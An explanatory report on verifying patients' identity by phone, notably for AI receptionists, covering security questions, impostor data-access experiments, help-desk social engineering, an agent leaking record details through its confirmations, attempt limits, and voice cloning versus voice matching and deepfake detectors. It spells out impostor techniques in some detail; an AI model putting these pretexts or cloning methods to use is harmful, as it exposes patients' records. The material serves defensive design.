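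Google published a much larger analysis six years later, covering hundreds of millions of questions and answers from millions of account recovery attempts. Bursztein and Caron (2015) reported in *New Research* that an attacker who guessed "pizza" had a 19.7% chance of matching an English-speaking user's favourite food. With ten guesses, an attacker had a 39% chance of naming a Korean-speaking user's city of birth. In the full study, *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, Bonneau, Caron and colleagues (2015) found that 37% of the users who admitted giving false answers did so to make them harder to guess. But these users tended to choose the same false answers, which made guessing easier. Clinics mostly avoid this problem because they ask for facts from the record instead of letting patients make up an answer.

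Harder questions mainly locked out the account owners. Users recalled a library card number 22% of the time and a frequent flyer number 9% of the time. Overall, 40% of English-speaking users in the US couldn't recall their answers when they needed them, while more than 80% could repeat a code that Google had texted them.

A clinic might hope to fix this by asking two questions. Bursztein and Caron worked through that case with the two questions that users found easiest:

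| Question | Owner recalls the answer | Attacker succeeds within ten guesses |
|---|---|---|
| City of birth | 79% | 6.9% |
| Father's middle name | 74% | 14.6% |
| Both together | 59% | 1% |

The second question sharply reduces the attacker's chances, but it also turns away about a quarter of the owners who would have passed with the first question alone. The combined figures are roughly the products of the separate ones (0.069 × 0.146 is about 0.01). Multiplying is correct only if a caller who gets one answer right is no more likely to get the other right. That is a reasonable assumption for a stranger guessing at random, but not for someone reading from a stolen file that contains both facts, or for the patient's brother. If the brother has a 95% chance of knowing each answer, a second question hardly affects him, but it still turns away genuine callers.

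Both studies are more than a decade old, and neither tested questions asked over the phone. People's memories and favorite foods probably haven't changed much since. But stolen data has become much easier to get, so impostors today have less need to guess.

### Asking for data in someone else's name

In *GDPArrrrr*, Pavur and Knerr (2019) tested something closer to a call to a clinic. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to copies of their personal data, much as HIPAA gives patients a right to their records. With Casey Knerr's consent, James Pavur sent requests in her name to about 150 organisations. He began with her full name, phone numbers, and email addresses that a stranger could find or guess, and wrote from an email account he had set up in her name.

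About a quarter of the organisations never replied. Of those that did, roughly two thirds revealed whether Knerr had used their services, and these included dating sites. Slightly more than half of the 150 held data about her, and their responses varied widely:

- About a quarter sent sensitive information without verifying who was asking.
- Another 15% asked for proof that the researchers thought an impostor could easily steal or forge, such as a signed statement.
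- About 40% asked for something this attacker couldn't supply, most often a message from the email address on file or a login to her account.
- About 5% said they had no data on her when they did.
- About 3% misread the letter and deleted her account.

The requests produced more than 60 items of personal information. One education company sent Knerr's full Social Security number without any identity check. Other organisations together disclosed ten digits of her bank card number, its expiry date and the issuing bank. Pavur sent the requests in two batches of 75 and strengthened the second with facts from the first. A clinic that discloses only an address may therefore give an impostor the answer to another organisation's identity check.

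Several organisations asked for strong proof of identity and then accepted less. A large gaming company wanted Knerr to log in, but sent the data anyway when she said she had forgotten her password. A British rail operator agreed to accept a postmarked envelope instead of a copy of her passport. An impostor can get past a clinic's check in the same way if the clinic accepts weaker proof from callers who say they can't complete it.

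A few organisations asked less common questions, such as which shop Knerr had last visited. An attacker who had only public information could not answer these, but someone who lives with the customer probably could.

The experiment had only one subject, whom the attacker knew. It was conducted by email, and the researchers didn't attempt a phone interview when an organisation asked for one. The sample was also too small to compare industries reliably. Still, charities and organisations with 100 to 1,000 employees accounted for about 70% of the mishandled requests, and many medical groups are about that size. *GDPR* (2020), a later paper on the same right of access, reports that 19 of 51 organisations were deceived by requests from a fake email address. The only health organisation tested was among the 19.

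Pavur and Knerr argue that the law put pressure on organisations. An impostor usually has to invent a reason for urgency, but the GDPR already imposed a one-month deadline, backed by large fines. US clinics will face similar pressure when the new 15-day limit for access requests takes effect. The researchers suggest that regulators promise not to punish organisations that refuse a suspicious request in good faith. For a clinic, the safest way to refuse is to offer a stronger check straight away, so that a genuine patient still gets her records on time.

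### What NIST permits

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) state that knowledge-based verification, which relies on questions about personal facts, "SHALL NOT be used for identity verification". NIST capitalizes "SHALL NOT" only in rules that allow no exceptions.

An organisation can still ask for a name and birth date. In NIST's process, it first works out which person a claim is about and later confirms that the applicant is that person. Names and birth dates belong to the first step, which corresponds to identification. To verify identity, NIST requires other evidence, such as the applicant returning a code sent to a phone that already belongs to the person, or a comparison with a photo on an identity document. NIST also allows knowledge questions as part of a fraud management programme. A clinic could therefore treat a wrong answer as a warning sign without treating a right answer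 as proof.

The guidelines bind federal agencies, not private clinics, and this part covers people proving their identity to open an account. NIST also withdrew security questions for returning users, so a clinic gains little by arguing that its patients showed identification at the front desk years ago and the phone check only has to recognise them. HIPAA doesn't incorporate either document, but a clinic that reads out test results to anyone with the right birth date would now have to explain why a step that NIST rules out is "reasonable".

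### The stranger with a stolen file

Impostors differ mainly in what they already know. A stranger may have bought a file of breached data with the patient's name, birth date, address and Social Security number. He can give the standard answers more fluently than many patients because he is reading them from a screen. But his file may be out of date, and he doesn't know what happened at her last appointment. If he doesn't know which clinic she uses, his first aim is to find out.

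Software can help him fill the gaps. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of privacy risks, notes that attackers can use language models to infer personal characteristics from public posts and to run personalised scams on a large scale. Organised fraudsters already use stolen patient data. *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (Recamara, 2026) describes a US case against two executives of marketing companies in Pakistan. Prosecutors charged them with using AI to fabricate recordings of Medicare patients agreeing to receive products, and with selling these alongside stolen patient data. The recordings and data supported about $703 million in fraudulent claims.

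A stranger is the easiest of these impostors to stop with a one-time code because he controls none of the patient's devices. This doesn't hold if he has taken over her phone number.

### The estranged partner or relative

An ex-husband can impersonate his former wife without stolen data. He knows her birth date, Social Security number, old addresses and regular doctor, and he may know her mother's maiden name. If they are still on the same insurance plan, he also knows her policy details. A knowledge check that uses these facts won't stop him, however many questions the clinic adds.

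He could also do the most harm, because he may want to know where she lives now, whether she is pregnant or what she has told a therapist, perhaps for use in a custody dispute. A stranger who wants to commit insurance fraud has little interest in this.

Asking about events since the separation would help a little, but the ex-husband may hear about them from children and mutual friends. A clinic can also let a patient who is worried about someone choose a spoken password in person. If he learns the password, she can replace it, which she can't do with a birth date. Some patients will forget it, as participants in Schechter and colleagues' study forgot a fifth of their answers within six months. The clinic then needs another way to verify them that doesn't rely on facts the ex-husband knows.

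### The professional with a rehearsed story

Some impostors rely more on a pretext than on facts. At about half past five one morning in December 2012, two Australian radio presenters rang King Edward VII's Hospital in London, where doctors were treating the Duchess of Cambridge for severe morning sickness. They pretended to be the Queen and Prince Charles, using accents they hadn't expected anyone to believe. The nurse answering the phone put them through to a colleague, who described the Duchess's condition, and the radio station broadcast the recording. The nurse who had transferred the call died by suicide three days after it.

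The standard questions wouldn't have helped, because the Duchess's birth date is public. The hospital needed a rule that employees give no information about her to any caller, whoever the caller claims to be, until they have called back on a number they already have. Such a rule also protects the employee, who doesn't have to decide alone whether to refuse someone claiming to be the Queen. Pavur and Knerr did not name the organisations that failed their test, partly because people can blame the employee who handled the request even when the employer's policy was at fault.

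Other callers prepare more thoroughly. *Social Engineering Attacks Targeting IT Help Desks in the Health Sector* (2024), an alert from the US health department's cybersecurity centre (HC3), describes calls to the help desks that hospital employees ring when they can't log in. The caller used a local area code and claimed to be an employee in a financial role. When the help desk asked for proof, the caller gave the last four digits of the employee's Social Security number, the corporate ID number and other personal details, which probably came from earlier breaches and professional networking sites. The caller then said their phone was broken and persuaded the help desk to register a new one to receive login codes. With that access, the attackers redirected payments meant for the hospital to their own bank accounts.

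In these calls the help desk asked the questions, and the impostor answered them correctly. The story about a broken phone mattered just as much, because it persuaded staff to abandon the stronger check. An impostor could use the same story on a clinic's patient line, since patients' phones do break and some AI receptionists already help patients get back into portal accounts. HC3 recommends calling the employee back on the number on record, and warns that an impostor may claim to be too busy to take the call. Some hospitals now require employees to come to the help desk in person. That is reasonable for a new login device, but requiring it of every patient would obstruct access to records.

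Later alerts describe more patient attackers. The July 2025 update to FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory about a criminal group that targets large companies and their contracted help desks, says that the group often spreads its work over several calls. The group first calls to learn what a help desk requires for a password reset. Next, it calls both employees and help desks to collect those details for a particular person. It calls to request the reset only once it has them, so no single employee hears enough to become suspicious.

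Criminals have continued to target health care. In *Threat groups ramp up social-engineering attacks against healthcare sector*, Jones (2026) reported in September that hackers linked to well-known criminal groups had recently phoned workers and tricked them into giving up their login details. *Health-ISAC Warns ShinyHunters Steals Healthcare Data in Rising Attacks*, a summary by the IT company Capstone Technologies Group, describes a warning from the health sector's threat-sharing centre about calls that lead to login protections being reset and then data being stolen.

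All of these attacks targeted people. Repeated pressure works less well on software with fixed rules, although impostors can manipulate language models in other ways. But impostors can prepare for software more easily, because they can call repeatedly to learn its questions and no employee will recognise their voice.

### Callers that are themselves software

Automated callers save impostors most of the work of this kind of rehearsal. Recamara writes that someone can instruct AI agents to phone an insurer thousands of times in a day. Kurt Spear, who leads financial investigations at the insurer Highmark, says the industry expected criminals to use AI against it and is "starting to see that".

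The best-known count of bot calls comes from Pindrop, which sells technology for detecting them. Jason Barr, its head of healthcare, says the company has customers that "have seen 15,000 bot calls in just a couple months", or about 250 a day. It's unclear from this statement whether each customer received that many or several did in total, and how many of the calls were attempts at fraud. Pindrop also has a commercial interest in a large number. The figure is reasonable evidence that health insurers receive many automated calls, but not of how often impostors succeed.

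Some callers with synthetic voices are harmless. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) reports that Grok Bot now phones businesses, negotiates bills and books appointments for paying subscribers. Failed checks are therefore a better warning sign than a synthetic voice. An assistant working for a real patient should give her details correctly and would not need to ask about forty other patients in the same afternoon.

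Automated calls can also distort a clinic's statistics. McConvey (2026), in *The agentic caller always rings at scale*, reports that AI callers can mimic legitimate customers, take up support capacity and skew measures of fraud and performance.

### How the check itself gives information away

Suppose a man has an old stolen file with Anna Reed's name, birth date and former address. He calls her clinic and gives the name and birth date. The AI receptionist replies, "Thanks, Anna. What's your address?" He now knows that she is a patient there and that the birth date is correct.

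On the next call he gives the old address. The agent says it doesn't match and asks whether she has moved from Mill Lane, an address that isn't in his file. He calls a third time and says "Mill Lane". The agent reads back "14 Mill Lane" to confirm it, accepts him as Anna and reminds him of her appointment with Dr Osei in oncology on Thursday.

Finally he rings the oncology desk and speaks to a human. He says he is Anna's brother and is driving her to see Dr Osei on Thursday, then asks how her treatment is going. He knows the doctor, the day and the address, so he sounds like a relative involved in her care, and HIPAA doesn't require such relatives to prove their identity.

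He started with three facts, and the clinic's agent supplied the others. If he were the person Anna had moved to get away from, the second and third calls would have been enough for him to find her.

For some patients, even the first reply does serious harm, because it reveals that they attend a fertility clinic, an HIV service or an addiction programme, which is itself sensitive. The dating sites in Pavur and Knerr's study made the same mistake when they revealed who had an account.

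A receptionist that confirms details is also useful to people who trade in stolen data, because it sorts correct records from outdated ones. NIST requires identity services to prevent failed applicants from working out which of their details were right. For a phone agent, this mostly comes down to wording:

| What the agent says | What an impostor learns | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| "That birth date doesn't match." | This person is a patient, and the birth date in the file is wrong | "I couldn't verify you with those details." |
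| "I can't find anyone with that name." | This person isn't a patient here, and any other reply means that someone is | "I couldn't verify you with those details." |
| "Are you still at 14 Mill Lane?" | The patient's home address | "What's your current address?" |
| "I'll text the number ending in 42." | This person is a patient, and part of her phone number | "If those details match our records, you'll get a code on the phone we have on file." |
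| "Is this about Thursday with Dr Osei?" | The doctor, the day and perhaps the illness | "How can I help?" |

### Ask, but never confirm

The agent should collect every answer before it compares any of them with the record. If it asks for an address only after the birth date has matched, a caller who is asked for the address learns that the birth date was right. Ordinary code can then make the comparison and return only "passed" or "failed" to the language model, so the model never receives the address on record and can't reveal it.

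The agent should also respond to every failed check with the same words and the same next step, whether the patient doesn't exist, the birth date is wrong or the address is out of date. Its response time should be consistent too. If the agent pauses for two seconds when it finds a record and answers instantly when it doesn't, an attentive caller can hear the difference.

Phone agents have to check what they heard, because speech recognition makes mistakes. An agent can safely say, "I heard the fourth of March 1962. Is that right?", as long as it repeats the caller's own words before looking at the record. Designers have to be careful with recognisers that use expected answers as hints. If the software gives the recogniser the address on file to improve accuracy, the recogniser may turn a caller's mumbled "Hill Lane" into the "14 Mill Lane" on file, which the agent then reads back.

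Vague failure messages frustrate genuine callers. A patient who moved last month may give her new address three times without learning that the clinic still has the old one. Patients in her position almost certainly outnumber impostors, but the agent can't tell them which answer failed without also helping impostors. It is better to transfer her to an employee who can see which answer failed and verify her by other means. The employee can't reveal which answer failed either, or impostors will fail the automated check on purpose to reach someone who will tell them.

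### Count failures by patient as well as by phone

Guessing is practical only if the clinic allows enough attempts. An impostor who knows a patient's birth year but not the day has 365 dates to try. If the agent allows three wrong answers per call and resets the count with each new call, he will find the date within 122 calls. An automated caller making 250 calls a day would need less than half a day. If the clinic instead allows five wrong answers per patient record, wherever the calls come from, his chance of success is 5 in 365, or about 1.4%.

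NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* apply this principle to logins. Organisations must limit failed attempts on each account, and requesting a new code doesn't reset the count. A clinic should likewise count a caller's failed attempts across every channel. Otherwise an impostor can make five attempts with the AI receptionist, five on the website and five with the front desk.

A limit per record doesn't stop someone who makes one guess about each of many patients. A caller with a list of 10,000 patients and their birth years could guess each birthday once and be right about 27 times, and no record would show more than one failure. The clinic therefore also needs a limit for each phone number. In Google's study of the equivalent problem online, Bonneau and colleagues describe limits per account and per IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Callers can change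 or falsify their phone numbers, so the clinic should also watch its overall failure rate. If 4% of callers normally fail the check and 15% fail on Tuesday night, someone should review the calls even if no patient or phone number has reached a limit.

Limiting failed attempts per record can let someone else lock a patient out. Her ex-husband, for example, could call and fail the check on purpose until she can't get in either. Reaching the limit should therefore block only verification by answering questions. The patient should still be able to verify herself with a code or through staff, and the clinic should tell her about the failed attempts using the contact details she has chosen.

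## Recognising a voice when voices can be cloned

Voice looks like a good replacement for personal questions, and some banks have used it that way for about a decade. A thief who buys a file of names and birth dates seldom gets recordings of the patients' voices with it, and patients can't forget their voices as they might a password. An AI receptionist already receives the caller's speech, so a clinic could add a voice match, an automatic comparison with a stored sample, without lengthening calls. In the cascade design, the language model gets only a transcript, so a separate program has to compare the audio.

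Software can now produce a voice clone, synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. A voice match measures how alike two voices are, so a good clone scores well.

### How a voice match works

A typical system works in four steps:

1. At enrolment, the patient records a sample. Some systems have her repeat a fixed phrase, while others collect speech from an ordinary conversation.
2. A neural network turns the recording into a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, called an embedding. Its developers have trained it on thousands of speakers to produce similar lists for the same person and different lists for different people, whatever the words.
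3. When someone later calls as that patient, the network makes a second list from the new speech, and the software calculates how similar the two lists are. A common measure is cosine similarity, a·b / (|a| × |b|), where a and b are the two lists. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction and is close to 0 when they are unrelated.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the caller passes.

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind, which served as the reference in an international challenge on fake speech. The system also adjusts each score for how the voices compare with other speakers, because some voices score high against almost everyone.

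Clinics can easily get enrolment wrong. If a clinic enrols people by phone after asking only for a birth date, an impostor can register his own voice as Anna Reed's. The system will then accept him and reject her. The clinic has to verify the patient by a stronger method before it stores the voice sample.

### Where to set the threshold

Anna never sounds exactly the same twice. She may be tired, on speakerphone or in a car, and her scores will vary from call to call. Other people's scores vary too, and some of them will overlap with hers, so every threshold produces both kinds of error. These figures are invented to show the pattern:

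| Threshold | Impostors who pass (false acceptance) | Patients who fail (false rejection) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 15% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 1% | 14% |

Researchers often summarise such a table with the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false acceptance and false rejection are equal. In the table above, it is 5%. *VoxENES 2026* (2026), a test of eight deepfake detectors, uses the same definition. A lower rate means a better system, but a clinic doesn't have to operate at the equal-error threshold. It might choose 0.6 for test results and offer another form of verification to the 14% of patients who fail the voice check.

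The reference system in Wang and colleagues' challenge had an equal error rate of about 5% when impostors used their own voices rather than cloned ones. At that rate, someone who tried to pass as 20 different patients could expect to succeed about once.

### Why a clone passes

An impostor can clone a voice from a recording of a few seconds of speech, according to the Microsoft study *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025). Many people have posted more than that online. A former partner who knows the answers to a patient's security questions probably also has years of voice messages and family videos that could be used to clone her voice.

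In Wang and colleagues' challenge, the reference system's error rates were much higher against cloned and converted voices than against ordinary impostors. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) shows why, through a small study with forensic voice examiners, who compare recordings for criminal cases. An examiner's software reports a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if both recordings are of the same speaker than if they are of different speakers. A ratio above 1 supports the conclusion that the speaker is the same. Like a phone system's voice match, the software calculates the ratio by comparing embeddings.

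In one study, researchers cloned the voices of four Czech public figures from about three minutes of speech each. One examiner compared the clones and genuine recordings with a separate sample of each person's real voice. A score above 1 counted as evidence that the real person was speaking. The genuine recordings scored between 3.1 and 388, while clones from YourTTS, an open-source system from 2022, all scored below 1. But clones from a 2024 version of ElevenLabs, a commercial service, scored 32.7, 14.9, 4.6 and 0.002, so three of the four passed that threshold. The examiner knew that some recordings were synthetic and was looking for them, but still didn't flag the two highest-scoring ElevenLabs clones.

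Four speakers are too few to estimate how often clones pass, but they do show that a cloned voice can get a score that favours a match with the person it imitates. Changing the threshold doesn't solve this, because one high enough to reject the clone that scored 32.7 would also have rejected at least one of the genuine recordings.

### From journalists' tests to fraud

In the first well-known failure of a bank's voice check, a person imitated the customer's voice without cloning it. In 2017 the BBC reporter Dan Simmons enrolled in HSBC's voice service, and his non-identical twin brother Joe got into the account by mimicking him. The bank let Joe keep trying until he succeeded on his eighth attempt. He could see balances and recent transactions but couldn't withdraw money.

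Six years later, Joseph Cox of Vice used ElevenLabs to clone his own voice and got into his account at Lloyds Bank. The bank also asked for his birth date, which added little protection. Both reporters were testing their own accounts, and both banks may have changed their systems since. A caller who can see a bank account but can't move money does limited damage, whereas the harm at a clinic comes from seeing the record at all.

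Criminals now use synthetic voices too. In May 2025 the FBI warned that impersonators had been posing as senior US officials since April. They used texts and AI-generated voice messages to build rapport with their targets, including current and former officials and their contacts, before getting into personal accounts (American Hospital Association, 2025). CyberScoop's *FBI warns of fake texts, deepfake calls impersonating senior U.S. officials* notes that the FBI gave few details, so the warning doesn't show how often the messages worked. That June, someone imitating Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them.

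These impostors were trying to convince people, and they used recorded messages, so the cloned voice didn't have to answer questions. The nearest health case is the Medicare fraud that Recamara described, but the fraudsters used fabricated recordings to support false bills, not to get records from a clinic.

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of someone using a cloned voice to obtain a patient's records from a health provider. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a call in which a clone passed the check would appear in the clinic's log as a normal call from the patient, and nobody would have a reason to listen to the recording.

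### What deepfake detectors measure

A deepfake detector is software that estimates whether speech is synthetic, not who is speaking. Developers train it on labelled examples of real and fake speech, and it learns to detect traces that speech generators leave in the sound, many of them inaudible to people. It gives each recording a score, and the clinic or vendor sets a threshold, as with a voice match.

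Wang and colleagues' challenge tested detectors on more than 680,000 recordings, with 16 kinds of attack that didn't appear in the training data. Two established detectors that the organisers ran for comparison had equal error rates above 29%. The best entry trained only on the challenge's data had a rate of 8.61%, and the best entry allowed to use outside data and pre-trained speech models had a rate of 2.59%. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) later analysed the challenge and found that detectors did worse against recordings altered to mislead them.

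The organisers calculated these low equal error rates using a threshold chosen after they knew which recordings were fake, but a clinic has to choose its threshold in advance. When the organisers also tested a threshold fixed beforehand, the entry with the 2.59% rate would have accepted every fake. It ranked the recordings well, but its scores were on a different scale from the threshold. A clinic should therefore ask vendors how often their product accepts fake voices and rejects real ones at the threshold it ships with.

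Detectors have improved quickly since then. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports that one company's detector catches at least 99.9% of the fakes from 15 of the challenge's 16 attacks. Some of the test recordings were sent through low-quality phone codecs, the programs that compress speech for a call, and others through real telephones. This is the vendor's own result on a two-year-old test, so it is weaker evidence of how well the detector handles newer voice generators.

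Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI, keeps the answers to its *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* private, which makes it harder for vendors to prepare for the test. The test has 4,524 short English clips, half real and half synthetic. In June 2026, Pindrop's detector wrongly flagged 6.2% of the real speech and missed 3.7% of the fakes. Reality Defender's wrongly flagged 53.7% of the real speech. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reports that by October, 13 of 28 systems were more than 95% accurate, and two from Neural Defend, the authors' employer, shared first place with 99.93%.

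These results are better evidence than a vendor's private test, but they still favour the detectors. The real speech comes from three public collections that developers commonly use for training. New entrants run the test themselves, send in their answers, and can see their score before deciding whether to publish it. Podonos has also released versions of the clips that imitate phone calls, but Selvarajan and colleagues say it has published no results for them.

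### Unfamiliar generators and phone lines

A detector can do very well on the kinds of recordings it trained on and much worse on others. In *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* (2026), a small detector had an equal error rate of 0.021% on familiar sources. On unfamiliar ones, it still accepted 98.4% of real speech but caught between 82.5% and 99.5% of the fakes, depending on the generator. The neural networks in the same test caught at least 94% of the unfamiliar fakes but accepted only 71.8% to 90.7% of the real speech. A clinic using the network that accepted the least real speech would have flagged more than a quarter of its genuine callers.

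Fakes that people have circulated are even harder to detect. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reviews results from Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of recordings from social media, detection platforms and public submissions. On these recordings, AUC, a standard accuracy measure, fell by about 50% compared with earlier tests. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real recording, so a drop this large would leave an almost perfect detector little better than guessing.

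Newer detectors handle this better but not perfectly. In *AT-ADD*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a challenge with generators the entrants hadn't trained on and real speech in 96 languages, some of it recorded on smartphones and in cars. They scored entries with Macro-F1, which gives real and fake speech equal weight, so a detector can't score well by calling everything fake. The winner scored 90.71%, compared with 76.73% for the organisers' best baseline. The top five entries made many of their mistakes on a few generators and on speech played through a loudspeaker.

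Phone lines can also make cloned voices harder to detect, because an ordinary call discards sound above 4 kHz, including some of the traces a detector may need. *SENTRY* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 1.25% on full-quality audio and 5.05% through a simulated phone line. The two tests used different speakers and generators, so the phone line may not account for the whole difference.

Delgado and colleagues tested clone detectors under the conditions closest to a clinic's. They had 80 people in several countries role-play genuine and fraudulent calls to a call centre, using their own phones and any of ten speech generators. They did not train the detectors on these calls. They set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of genuine speech, and averaged its results over decisions made after 2 to 15 seconds of speech. The best overall detector caught 88.2% of the clones fed directly into the call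 and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker.

That detector was trained partly on fakes that the researchers had sent through real phone calls. A small model with this kind of training did better than models about 90 times its size without it. The most useful question a clinic can ask a vendor is therefore probably whether the detector's training data included real phone calls.

### What people can hear

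Staff who take over a difficult call can't make up for a weak detector by listening carefully. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online game. For each audio clip, players decided whether it was real and then learned the answer. They correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes, and 61.3% of those from commercial services such as ElevenLabs.

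The share of fakes that people caught has hardly changed since a similar study in 2021, when it was 72.9%. However, people have become more suspicious of real voices, and the share of real clips they correctly accepted fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. A receptionist with the newer error rate would doubt more than a third of genuine patients.

Players improved with practice, from 67% overall in their first five rounds to 71% after fifteen, then levelled off. The game offered difficult fakes more often than easy ones, which lowered the scores somewhat. But players could replay each clip and knew that about half were fake, while a receptionist hears the caller once and isn't expecting a clone.

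*I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) reports a smaller test in which listeners marked which parts of a recording were synthetic. Their majority vote didn't correctly identify any of the five fully synthetic recordings, even though they rated those recordings lowest for sound quality. Poor sound quality evidently doesn't always make people suspect that a caller's voice is synthetic, perhaps because many real calls also sound poor.

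Professional training helps only partly. Malinka and colleagues had two of the three people in the Czech Republic who routinely do this forensic work listen to individual sentences without their usual tools. One accepted all 16 genuine Czech sentences but caught only four of the 16 fully synthetic ElevenLabs sentences. The other caught all 16 synthetic sentences but judged 11 of the 16 genuine ones to be synthetic. In effect, they had chosen different thresholds for calling a voice synthetic, and neither could avoid the trade-off between missing fakes and rejecting genuine speech.

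### Why most alarms are false

If cloned voices are rare, most of the calls flagged by even an accurate detector will be from genuine callers. For example, if a health system gets 100,000 calls, 20 of them use a cloned voice. Suppose its detector catches 95% of clones and wrongly flags 2% of genuine callers. It will correctly flag 19 calls and wrongly flag about 2,000 (2% of 99,980), so fewer than one in 100 flags will be correct.

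The same calculation with error rates from actual tests gives these results:

| Detector and test | Clones caught | Genuine callers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative detector | 19 of 20 | 2,000 | 1 in 106 |
| Delgado and colleagues, clone fed into the call | about 18 | 1,000 | 1 in 58 |
| Delgado and colleagues, clone played through a loudspeaker | about 15 | 1,000 | 1 in 67 |
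| Pindrop, in Podonos' test | about 19 | 6,200 | 1 in 323 |
| Neural Defend, in Podonos' test | about 20 | 100 | 1 in 6 |

Only the two rows from Delgado and colleagues use phone calls. The others would probably look worse on a real phone line.

The share of alarms that are genuine depends as much on the number of cloned calls as on the detector. If 2,000 of the calls used clones instead of 20, about half of the illustrative detector's alarms would be genuine. Nobody has a good estimate of how many calls to clinics use clones, so a vendor can't honestly promise that most of its alarms will be genuine.

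The detector is still useful. A flag raises the chance that a caller's voice is cloned from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 106, but she is almost certainly a patient. The sensible response therefore depends on how much it inconveniences her. Hanging up on her would be indefensible, but asking for a one-time code takes her less than a minute. If staff spend three minutes on each flagged call, the 2,000 false alarms will take the clinic about 100 hours.

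In Wang and colleagues' challenge, the organisers assumed that 5% of recordings were fake and that accepting a fake was ten times as harmful as rejecting a real voice. With one clone in 5,000 calls, the same threshold would make sense only if accepting a clone were about 2,600 times as harmful. That ratio is believable if flagging a caller leads to a quick extra check, but not if it stops a patient from getting her medicine.

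### Patients with synthetic voices

A detector may correctly flag synthetic speech but wrongly implicate a legitimate caller, because it cannot determine whether the caller has permission to use the synthetic voice.

Some patients who can't speak type their words into a device that reads them aloud. People with motor neurone disease, which gradually takes away speech, can record their voices early on and later speak through a clone of their own voice. The clone may pass a voice match while the detector flags it as synthetic, and both results would be correct. The patients' AI assistants described earlier also call in synthetic voices, and their number is likely to grow faster than the number of patients who speak through a device.

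If 500 of the 100,000 calls came from AI assistants and speech aids working for real patients, a perfect detector would flag them along with the 20 clones, and only one flagged call in 26 would come from an impostor. An AI receptionist therefore shouldn't refuse calls because the voice is synthetic. It should verify patients by a method that doesn't depend on how the caller sounds, and let them note in their records that they use a speech aid. The note shouldn't exempt callers from other checks, because an impostor could use it to explain his own synthetic voice.

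### Is voice useful as one signal among several?

Companies that sell voice checks usually argue that a voice match takes no effort from the caller, a deepfake detector addresses its main weakness, and other checks address the rest. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than some marketing suggests.

Biometric Update's *Aurigin AI shows top-tier audio deepfake detection accuracy in new benchmark* reports Aurigin AI's claim that its technology assures the legitimacy of voice biometrics with 96.75% accuracy. The figure comes from Podonos' test of synthetic speech detection, in which the technology missed 5% of fakes. The test didn't include voice matching, so it can't show how often an impostor would pass a system that combines matching with deepfake detection.

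In a second part of their challenge, Wang and colleagues tested voice matching combined with fake detection. They measured the error rate at the settings where three mistakes are equally likely: rejecting the genuine speaker, accepting another person and accepting a fake. The lowest rate any entrant reported was 4.32%. That is far better than a voice match alone, but a system with that rate would still reject about one genuine caller in 23, and an impostor with a clone would have about the same chance of getting in on each attempt.

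The two programs also examine the same few seconds of sound. A bad line may cause both to make errors at once, so a clinic can't multiply their error rates to get a combined rate, just as it can't with two personal questions. A one-time code adds more protection because it tests something other than the caller's speech.

Voice is more useful as a reason for suspicion than as proof of identity. If a caller knows all of Anna's details but sounds nothing like her, the clinic should ask for stronger proof. This would catch a stranger who has bought stolen data but hasn't cloned her voice. However, a good match shouldn't let a caller skip a check that others have to pass, because a cloned voice would match too.

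Some systems also compare callers' voices with each other to find one person asking about many patients. This works only if false matches are very rare. If the software compares one caller with 1,000 others and wrongly matches 5% of them, it will produce about 50 false matches. If it wrongly matches 1 in 10,000, it will produce about one false match for every ten callers.

### Voices that match less well

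Average error rates can hide large differences between groups of patients. Hutiri and Ding (2022) found in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* that systems trained and tested on a widely used collection of celebrity recordings did significantly worse for women and for people from outside the US. Nationality is only a rough guide to accent, but the result suggests that a single threshold for accepting a voice match will wrongly reject patients from some groups more often than others.

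Deepfake detectors show similar differences. *DeepFense*, a comparison of detector designs and training data, found severe biases by language, speaker gender and audio quality, even in high-performing models. The software may therefore be more likely to flag a patient with an old phone or a weak signal as fake than one calling from a quiet office.

Age and illness can make a patient sound unlike her enrolment sample. Voices change over the years, and an adolescent's can change within months. A stroke, Parkinson's disease, throat surgery or a bad chest infection can also change a voice. The studies above don't measure how much these conditions raise error rates. Error rates for a bank's customers wouldn't answer this, because people mostly call a clinic when something is wrong with them. A clinic that wants to use voice should test it on consenting patients with these conditions and report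 false rejections separately for each group.

### What NIST and state laws say

The biometrics section of NIST's guidelines on logging in states that "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used". It allows other biometrics, such as fingerprints and faces, only together with a physical device that the user possesses, and requires organisations to offer a non-biometric alternative.

NIST also sets accuracy standards for the biometrics it allows. A system may accept no more than one impostor in 10,000, and it must meet this limit for every demographic group at the same threshold. It should also reject fewer than 5% of genuine users. Wang and colleagues' reference voice system rejected about 5% of genuine speakers, but at that setting it also accepted about 5% of impostors, roughly 500 times NIST's limit, even though none of them used cloned voices.

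Private clinics aren't bound by these rules, but a voice match, like a birth date, is now hard to defend as the only check before disclosing test results. Using voice to trigger a further check is easier to justify, because the caller still has to prove her identity another way.

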